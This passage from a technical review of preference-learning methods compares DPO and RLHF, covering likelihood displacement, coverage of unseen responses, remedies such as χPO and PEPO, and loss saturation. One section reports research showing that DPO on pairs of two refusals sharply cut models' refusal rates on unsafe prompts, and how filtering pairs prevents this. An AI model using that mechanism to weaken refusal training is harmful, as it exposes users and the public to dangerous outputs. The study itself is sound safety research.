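| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
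| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though identity preference optimisation did better than both for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while training on benchmark data raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was also clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if the model's inability to represent every policy caused the difference.

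That explanation may be wrong, because the proof does not cover the version of the method used in the experiments. In the theory, possible responses far outnumber parameters, so many values of δ satisfy the constraint. In the experiments, the model has eight billion parameters and the training program applies the constraint to only a few pairs at a time. The derivatives for so few responses are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint. The program therefore replaces the strict constraint with a penalty and adds a term that stops δ from shrinking to zero. The gains may have some other cause, such as the extra variables absorbing part of each label.

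The language-model experiments also left out two-stage RLHF, so they do not show that AuxDPO comes closer to RLHF's result. AuxDPO needs more memory than DPO. For the 8B model, it used about 82 gigabytes on most of the graphics processors, compared with 29 for DPO.

### When each method does better

In the one-parameter example, the reward model is perfect and only the policy is limited in what it can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also covers reward models that cannot express the true reward. It assumes unlimited data and complete optimisation, and scores each final policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

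| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express π* | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot express π* | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

Their examples use the same policy family as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0, let β be 0.1, and let all pairs be equally common. Judges prefer response 1 to response 3, which favours a higher θ, and prefer response 2 to response 3 equally strongly, which favours a lower θ. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform policy and scores 0.67. RLHF with the true reward puts almost all the probability on one of the two good responses and scores 0.89. The gap disappears when β is above about 0.33, because the RLHF optimum is then uniform too. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on an unusually symmetrical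 reward. In their own example, DPO produces a worse policy than the one it started from.

In the reverse case, the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score response 3 exactly halfway between responses 1 and 2. The best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy and scores 0.67. DPO has no separate reward model, so it still finds π*, which splits its probability almost evenly between the two good responses, and scores 0.96. A real reward model might have such limits because it is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for a policy of 175 billion.

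RLHF and DPO agree even when neither model can express its target, provided the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly. Both methods then fit the same reward, and the DPO policy is already optimal for it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved a similar result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). Their version with a reference policy also requires the policy class to contain the optimum, because they define the matching rewards by log π rather than log(π/π_ref).

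When one class is strictly larger than the other, either method can do better, but the proofs rely on very artificial cases. In one, RLHF outperforms DPO with a reward model that contains only one fixed reward and so learns nothing from the data. In another, a more flexible reward model fits the preferences better but exaggerates the reward, so the RLHF policy moves too far and scores about five millionths lower than DPO. These cases rule out a general theorem but don't indicate what to expect in practice.

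Collecting new comparisons during training can also change the result. In online DPO, the current policy generates the pairs and judges compare them. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β = 1, and θ must stay between −2 and 2. With a fixed dataset of equally common pairs, DPO settles at θ = 0.76 and scores 15.6, as does RLHF if its reward model has the same limits. Comparisons of responses 2 and 3 keep θ low. Online, those comparisons become rare as response 1 becomes more likely, so θ rises to 2 and the score rises to 20.3. In the symmetrical example, though, online DPO still stays at the uniform policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

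Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. When both were limited, RLHF again did worse, presumably because its reward model was weaker than its policy. The experiments show that the theory can describe a real network, but the researchers chose restrictions severe enough to produce the effect.

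### A reward can be simpler than its policy

RLHF might also have an advantage even when the reward model and the policy can both represent their targets, if the reward is easier to learn from limited data. Swamy and colleagues argue that it often is. In their example of a maze, a reward model needs to learn that judges prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy learned directly needs examples that show the right direction at every point.

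The argument must account for the one-to-one correspondence between rewards and policies. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but computing the optimal policy for a reward requires the soft value of every partial response, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning. A policy's next-token probabilities contain those values, so DPO has to learn them from the preference data, whereas a reward model only has to score complete responses.

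Swamy and colleagues combine this with the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could express complicated ones. On their hypothesis, reward modelling finds a relatively simple reward, so reinforcement learning considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They prove that if reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, the result is the same as fitting the preference data directly over that smaller set of policies. DPO searches the whole set. The theorem does not prove that networks tend to learn simple rewards, or that a simple reward can explain human preferences. The paper supports these claims with summarisation experiments, whose results fit the hypothesis.

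The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish when a response is a single token, because there are no later tokens to plan for and the policy is as easy to learn as the reward. The same is true if the reward is as complicated as the policy, for example if it measures word overlap with a particular reference answer for each prompt. With unlimited data, the preferences would determine the policy completely, so a simpler reward would not help. However, no amount of data removes the error in the one-parameter example.

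Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example in which DPO needs more data than learning a reward model. Each response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. The policy's probability for that token must also reflect the token's soft value, which depends on how the reference policy would continue and generally involves all d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that uses at most k features can reach an error of order (k log d)/n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

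But finding the best k features is computationally hard in general. For a practical method, the paper proves only an error bound of order √(k log d/n), and its lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d². In the same example with a million comparisons, the practical method's error bound is about 0.008, while DPO's error is about 0.001. So the theorem does not prove that a practical reward model does better. An earlier analysis of linear rewards, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), found bounds that can favour DPO. Shi and colleagues summarise the statistical error as of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, so DPO's is smaller once n exceeds d/β².

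Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute a related explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β at 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may rank every pair correctly and still solve the problem only once in 45 million attempts.

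One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward of a Pythia-1B model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the model with the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

This result fits the derivation of DPO better than it fits Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, because RLHF with the same β and reward margin would have the same optimum and would also rarely find a route. But the task may be unusually easy for an implicit reward. Every rejected response was an ordering of the points with at least one missing connection, so the model could lower the probability of the token where the gap appears, without planning ahead. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence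 on exact wording. Raising a response's implicit reward may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it. In their tests, implicit rewards did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

### Is the reward model useless?

DPO has encouraged the informal view that the reward model contributes nothing. On this view, RLHF compresses the preference data into a reward, then recovers the policy that direct training would have found. Swamy and colleagues point out that information theory seems to support this, because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and scoring new responses with it adds no human judgements.

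But the amount of information does not determine what a limited model learns from it. In the one-parameter example, DPO and RLHF receive the same comparisons. The reward model can represent response 2 as the best even though the policy cannot express all three reward differences, and RLHF uses this to choose a better θ. The reward model is redundant in this example only if it has the same restrictions as the policy.

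The reading also overestimates reward models in some cases. When the reward model had to score response 3 halfway between the other two, it lost the preference information that DPO needed to find π*, and RLHF stayed at the reference policy.

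## What paired comparisons leave undetermined

In most of the examples so far, judges compared all the responses a policy could give, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. Real preference data usually contain only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy, and not on the probability of any other response.

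Suppose a prompt has one preferred response, one rejected response and a group of others that nobody has judged. The table shows the reference policy and two policies that training might produce, with β = 1.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
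| Second | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.095 | 1.39 |

Under both trained policies the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so h is log 10, or 2.30, and the loss is 0.095. The second policy's probabilities for the pair are the first policy's multiplied by 0.055, and this common factor cancels in h. The first policy makes the preferred response almost twice as likely as it was before training, whereas the second cuts its probability by nine tenths and produces nearly all its output from the group that no judge has seen.

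### Coverage and connection

One more comparison, between the preferred response and the others treated as a single response, could separate the two policies. The first policy's implicit rewards imply that judges would choose the preferred response 65% of the time, and the second policy's imply 2%, but the data contain no such comparison.

In general, the comparisons remove this freedom if they link all the responses to the prompt, directly or through other responses. Including every response in some comparison is not enough. Suppose a prompt has four responses, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and judges compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If the correct ratio within each pair is 3 to 1, the policies (0.375, 0.125, 0.375, 0.125) and (0.675, 0.225, 0.075, 0.025) both fit perfectly. When the comparisons leave k unlinked groups of responses, they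 determine the proportions within each group but do not determine how the policy divides its probability among the groups, which takes k − 1 numbers to specify.

Language data never come close to meeting these conditions. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so one comparison for a prompt leaves almost as many groups as responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe this problem with a matrix Q that has one row for each comparison and one column for each combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying Q by the vector of all log-ratios log(π/π_ref) gives the gap h for every pair in the data. A million comparisons can therefore fix at most a million numbers,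 however many responses exist. Q is rank-deficient, so some changes to the log-ratios leave every h, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

From this they derive that the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses if some such change involves only responses in the data and every prompt has at least one response outside the data. In their example there are three responses, and the data contain one judgement for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, and so, in the limit, does (0, 0, 1).

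The first condition always holds, although they regard it as the harder one to meet and suggest conflicting judgements as a way to meet it. Adding the same constant to the log-ratio of every response in the data leaves each h unchanged, because the constant is added once and subtracted once. Conflicting judgements matter because, without them, this loss would keep falling as the margin grew and would have no minimum for the proposition to describe.

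### What sampling from the policy adds

The first stage of RLHF has the same gap. If the preferred response is never compared with the others in the data, the data don't determine the others' reward. The reward model still scores them by generalising from the texts it was trained on.

The second stage then uses that score whenever the policy generates such a response, and its KL penalty applies to the whole distribution. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 2.30 and the rejected one 0. If it scores the others 1.15, halfway between, the best policy with β = 1 is (0.795, 0.079, 0.126). RLHF would end at the second policy in the table only if the reward model scored the others 6.17, far above the preferred response. RLHF therefore determines how much probability the other responses get. The KL penalty limits the damage from scoring errors but does not detect them, so whether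 that probability is right depends on how well the reward model generalises.

DPO training has no step at which the policy's other responses get a score or a penalty. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show how much this omission matters by deriving the DPO loss from a different objective, in which the KL-style penalty covers only the responses in the data:

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ_{y in data} π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

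The best policy for this objective can put probability on the best unseen response without paying any penalty. Call that response's reward r_max. At the optimum, moving a little probability between it and a response in the data must bring no gain, so

r(y) − β [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] = r_max

If r(y) is no higher than r_max, the log-ratio is at most −1, so the response, whether preferred or rejected, falls to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. In the example, if the other responses are exactly as good as the preferred one, the best policy is (0.147, 0.015, 0.838). The ratio within the pair is still 10, and the DPO loss is still 0.095. Asadi and colleagues prove that this objective leads to the standard DPO loss in general, because the terms that differ from the RLHF derivation cancel within a pair.

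The same loss can thus be derived from an objective that preserves the preferred response's probability and from one that lets it fall. This does not prove that training will lower that probability. When Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with DPO and measured the KL divergence on freshly sampled responses, a larger β still kept the policy closer to the reference. They suggest that training does little to shift a model's probability towards text very different from the data.

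### Why preferred responses become less likely

The loss does not distinguish between these policies, so which one training reaches depends on the network and the training algorithm. If each response had its own adjustable output score, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities (by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum), gradient descent would raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. The preferred response's probability would therefore always rise. In the example, training would arrive at (0.795, 0.079, 0.126).

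A language model cannot adjust the probability of each response independently. It summarises the text so far in one vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. Changing the embedding therefore changes the scores of all tokens. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the result, which it calls likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

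An example with one-dimensional vectors shows how this happens. Let the tokens Yes, No and Never have the values 2, −2 and −3. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference, −2 − (−3) = 1. For each unit of movement, the score of Yes rises by 2, No's falls by 2 and Never's falls by 3. If the probabilities start at 0.1 for Yes, 0.8 for No and 0.1 for Never, the average change in score is −1.7. Each token's log-probability initially changes at the rate of its own score minus this average: +3.7 for Yes, −0.3 for No and −1.3 for Never. The gap between No and Never widens, which lowers the loss, but both tokens become less likely and the probability they lose goes to Yes, the opposite answer.

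Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the preferred token's probability. Displacement occurs when the opposing effect through the shared embedding is stronger. According to the theorem, the preferred token gains less probability, or loses more, the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors.

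Razin and colleagues found the same behaviour in real models. Their prompts were questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
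|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, and Yes with a leading space |

The researchers call the last row benign displacement because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. The other rows include catastrophic displacement, where it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples or the initial fine-tuning. These factors may make it worse, but it also occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

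For longer responses, the analysis yields a measure of similarity between the two members of a pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as freely trainable and sets several coefficients to one, so the researchers tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each set separately. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose for the lowest scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the texts and the inner product of their final embeddings, did not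 predict displacement.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reports that probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about, and that responses in low-probability regions lose disproportionately more. The fall in probability tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in every later pass.

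### When the lost probability goes to harmful answers

Displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. It is a greater risk in safety training, because a model that already refuses most dangerous requests will often produce two refusals for the same prompt.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that a model should refuse. They had each model write two responses per prompt, marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded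 compliance over refusal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with larger shares the rates fell again. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. Developers using DPO for safety training can apply this by choosing pairs whose responses differ in the property they want to train.

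### When a fall is what the data teach

The optimal RLHF policy can itself make a preferred response less likely, as in the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so a falling probability is not always an error. Rafailov and colleagues compared summarisation models at different stages of training and found that win rates at first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and got worse only beyond a certain point.

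Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further and argue in *Differential Information* that displacement can be part of what a policy learns from preference data. If the reference policy gives a stock answer a probability of 0.7 and a better policy would spread probability over more answers, the stock answer has to become less likely, even if judges preferred it to the response it was paired with. They describe the change from the reference policy π_ref to a policy π by a distribution q proportional to π/π_ref. On their account, learning a q with higher entropy than the reference policy, meaning one spread over more responses, smooths the policy and lowers its peaks, while learning a q with lower entropy sharpens it.

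They estimated these entropies for Mistral-7B. On UltraFeedback the estimates for q ranged from 464 to 696, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference policy. On Magpie-Pro, another instruction dataset, they ranged from 694 to 882, compared with 418. On both datasets, the preferred responses became less likely during DPO training.

The entropy criterion is weaker than it appears from these figures, because the argument behind it is only qualitative and has simple counterexamples. If training changes a policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), q is (0.48, 0.31, 0.21). The entropy of q is 1.04, higher than the reference policy's 0.80, even though the policy has become less spread out. If training does not change the policy, q is uniform and has the highest possible entropy.

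A second experiment supports the broader view without relying on that criterion. Won and colleagues built a variant of DPO that raises the preferred response's likelihood without raising the rejected one's. After training on Magpie-Pro, the variant won 19.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4% across different values of β. After training on a second Magpie dataset, it won 24.0%, below DPO's range of 25.4% to 30.0%. The variant did better than DPO on questions that test knowledge. Preventing displacement may therefore hurt performance on open-ended tasks and help where there is one right answer, though the variant also changes the training in other ways.

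### Holding the probabilities in place

The simplest remedy is to add a term −α log π(y_w|x) to the loss, which falls as the preferred response becomes more likely. With α at 0.1, the first policy in the opening example has a total loss of 0.127 and the second 0.417, so the tie is broken. However, adding the term assumes that preferred responses are worth imitating. Among the policies with the same ratio of 10, the total loss is lowest at (0.909, 0.091, 0), which gives the other responses no probability even though there is no evidence that they are worse. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering the data did.

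One version of this method guarantees that the trained policy will perform at least about as well as any other policy that the data cover well, provided the added term uses responses from a baseline policy that the data also cover well. The proof requires the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. The set of language models with a fixed architecture is not convex. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the guarantee fails without convexity.

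C2-DPO instead limits how far the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses can move from its value under the reference policy. If that total had to stay at 0.8, for instance, the first policy would be the only one with a ratio of 10. Asadi and colleagues report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, using three models of up to 13 billion parameters. They prove that their constraints control displacement, but this does not guarantee the quality of the resulting policy. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy lowers the total for the two worse responses from 0.8 to 0.47. If the data compared only those two, a strict constraint on their total would rule that policy out.

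Pipano and colleagues generalise the penalty to Σ π_ref f(u), where u is π/π_ref, and extend the result about an objective that penalises only the responses in the data. If some unseen response is at least as good, u for the responses in the data can be no higher than the value at which f is lowest. For KL, where f(u) = u log u, that value is 1/e. They therefore recommend functions that are lowest at 1 or above, and test f(u) = (log u)²/2 under the name SquaredPO. They prove that this condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In their experiments, SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, though by less than DPO did.

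After four passes through the data, the DPO model won 34.7% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the SquaredPO model won 51.0%. The 51.0% may mostly reflect how little SquaredPO changed the model. Both methods used a β of 0.01, a standard choice for DPO. At that setting, DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 100 to reach a margin of 1. If the preferred response keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches the same margin when the rejected response falls to 3.4% of its reference probability, a gap of only 3.4.

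### Caution about unseen responses

The χ² penalty grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a response far more likely than the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues add the KL penalty to it, which keeps every probability positive, as the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires. Their method, χPO, replaces log u in the DPO margin with u + log u, where u is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and clips the margin to a fixed range. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

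Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses: a safe one, a poor one and two rare ones, A and B. The reward model allows two hypotheses: either A is excellent and B worthless, or the reverse. In ten comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, there is a 12% chance that neither A nor B appears, in which case both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The table shows what happens if training settles on B when A is the excellent one.

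| | Safe | A | B | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the safe one that judges tended to prefer. RLHF with this reward model and a KL penalty would produce the same policy, so sampling from the policy doesn't help when the reward model is wrong about the sampled responses. In this small case, a β of 0.5 would raise DPO's average reward to 0.33. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that no choice of β is good enough in general.

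The guarantee for χPO compares it with any other policy π′. Let C be the average of π′/π_ref over responses sampled from π′, which measures how well the reference policy covers π′. A policy that always gives the safe response has a C of 2, and one that always gives A has a C of 20. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's average reward is below that of π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even when π′ is well covered.

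The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the policy class contains the optimum for the combined penalty, and that the differences in implicit reward are bounded. The best β depends on C, which a developer won't know, and choosing β without it gives a bound proportional to C/√n. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The theorem also requires the responses in the data to come from the reference policy. UltraFeedback doesn't meet this condition for most models, because its responses come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4.

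*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that condition. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO applies a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, gives each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, and then normalises. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. If we leave out the correction, the minima are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, which normalise to 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. The second response loses most of its probability because only one policy rates it as likely.

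PEPO's shortfall against a comparison policy is also at most proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C now measures coverage by the data's unknown distribution. The developer does not need to know C either. However, the proof covers only the tabular case, where the model stores a separate value for every prompt-response pair. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, and the required number of policies grows with the logarithm of that number's square. For 100-token responses, the proof requires more than 7,500 policies, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three. Policies that all start from the same reference model may also generalise to unseen text in the same wrong way, and taking the minimum would not reveal an error they share.

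PEPO nonetheless performed well in experiments. After training on UltraFeedback, its Llama model won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a likelihood term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These runs used a less compute-intensive approximation that takes the minimum token by token. PEPO needs all its policies whenever it generates text, and it doesn't produce a single trained model that a later stage of training could start from.

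### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect the missing comparisons by training online, with new pairs sampled from the current policy. If training had drifted to the second policy of the opening example, 91% of new pairs would contain two responses from the unjudged group, and about 8% would set the preferred response against one from that group. Under the policy's implicit rewards, the preferred response has only a 2% chance of being chosen in these mixed pairs. If judges do choose it, each such pair has a loss of 3.9, and training moves probability back toward the preferred response.

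Of these remedies, only this one adds evidence about the responses the policy has begun to favour. It needs reliable judges throughout training, which makes it expensive. Barla and colleagues note that methods of this kind can achieve guarantees that depend only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. But the policy can only learn about responses it sometimes writes, so a good response that has become very rare may never appear in a comparison again.

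Sampling also has to continue during training. In the refusal experiment, the models being trained had written all the responses, but only once, before training began. As refusals became less likely, the training data included no new pairs showing that the models had started to comply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical problem for methods of this family.

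## How the log-sigmoid loss saturates

Preference data don't determine the probability of responses that judges never compared. Even for a pair that judges did compare, the data may not determine how strongly the policy should favour the preferred response. When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. The final policy then depends on how training slows down and what stops it.

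### The gradient and its weight

The loss for one pair, −log σ(m), can also be written log(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative is

dL/dm = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −σ(−m)

The reference policy's terms in m are constants, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The bracket gives the direction of the update for this pair, and the weight σ(−m) scales its size.

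In the Bradley–Terry model, σ(−m) is the predicted probability that a judge would choose the rejected response. The weight is therefore the gap between 1 and the predicted probability of the recorded choice. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through a simple case where the log-ratio is a weighted sum of features of the text, minus a normalising constant. Every step for a pair then has the same direction, given by the difference between the features of its two responses, and the steps get shorter as the margin grows.

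This weight multiplies both terms in the bracket. If training widens the margin mainly by making y_l less likely, the term that makes y_w more likely also shrinks.

Without the weight, the loss would be −m, a straight line, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin would get the same push as pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the language model degenerate.

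### Flat on one side

The table shows how the loss behaves at several margins. The curvature is the second derivative of the loss, σ(m)σ(−m), and measures how quickly the slope changes.

| Margin m | Loss | Weight σ(−m) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

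The curvature is small at both −4 and 4. At −4 the slope is close to its limit of −1, so the loss is nearly a straight line, while at 4 the slope is close to zero. The loss therefore saturates only for pairs with a large positive margin, which the implicit reward already ranks correctly.

Without the logarithm, the loss would be −σ(m), which flattens on both sides. Training on it would do almost nothing for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Its slope is −σ(m)σ(−m), so its weight is the curvature column of the table. Pairs with margins of −4 and 4 both get a weight of 0.018, whereas the log-sigmoid loss gives the pair at −4 a weight of 0.982. At −8, the log-sigmoid weight is about 3,000 times the weight from −σ(m).

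Every pair starts DPO training with a margin of zero, where both losses have useful gradients. A pair's margin becomes strongly negative only when updates for other pairs push it there, which may mean that its label conflicts with the rest of the data.

### Mislabelled pairs

Suppose the model has learned from many similar pairs that A is better than B by a margin of 4, and a labeller marks B as better by mistake. The mislabelled pair has a margin of −4 and a weight of 0.982, about 55 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 4. In general, the ratio between the two weights is e^m, where m is the margin in favour of the correct answer.

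A few mistaken labels can therefore offset many correct ones. If one label in 56 favours B, the opposing gradients balance at a margin of 4, and the model predicts that judges will choose A 98.2% of the time. This is how cross-entropy recovers the frequencies in the data. The loss treats labels from people who really prefer B the same way as slips. If the minority labels are real preferences, a developer wants them to have this strong effect. If they are slips, the model learns the labellers' error rate along with their preferences.

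If the loss is −σ(m), opposing labels on the same pair always produce gradients of equal magnitude, because the gradient weight is the same at m and −m. This loss differs from absolute error only by a constant, since 1 − σ(m) is the distance between the prediction and a label of 1. It resists mislabelling, but if even a slight majority of labels favours one response, training drives the margin towards infinity.

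Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a recorded choice then becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(m), so the loss for a pair can never exceed −log 0.05, or 3.0, whereas the loss in ordinary DPO has no upper limit. At a margin of m = −4, the pair's gradient weight is 0.24, compared with 0.98 in ordinary DPO.

### A vanishing gradient without a minimum

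With hard labels, the DPO gradient tends to zero as the margin grows, but no finite margin minimises the loss, so a vanishing gradient does not mean that learning has ended.

If a proportion p of judges prefer y_w to y_l, the slope of the average loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p. The slope is zero when the predicted probability σ(m) equals p, so the best margin is logit(p). This is 2.2 when p is 0.9, 4.6 when p is 0.99, and 6.9 when p is 0.999. At these margins, the gradients from opposing labels cancel, and a larger margin would raise the loss. When p is 1, there are no opposing labels, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and the best margin is infinite.

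A simple equation shows how slowly the margin then grows. If the steps are small and only the weight changes, a single pair follows

dm/dt = σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Multiplying out gives (1 + e^m) dm = dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

m + e^m = t + 1

For large margins, e^m dominates the left-hand side, so m is approximately log t. The margin reaches 2 at t = 8.4, 4 at t = 57.6 and 8 at t = 2,988. Going from 4 to 8 therefore takes about 50 times as long as reaching 4. The margin still keeps growing without limit, because log t has no upper bound. If 10% of the labels went the other way, the right-hand side would be 0.9 − σ(m), and the margin would settle at 2.2.

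The equation sets the factor β²‖∇h‖² equal to 1. In a real network, ‖∇h‖ changes during training, so the logarithm is only a rough guide.

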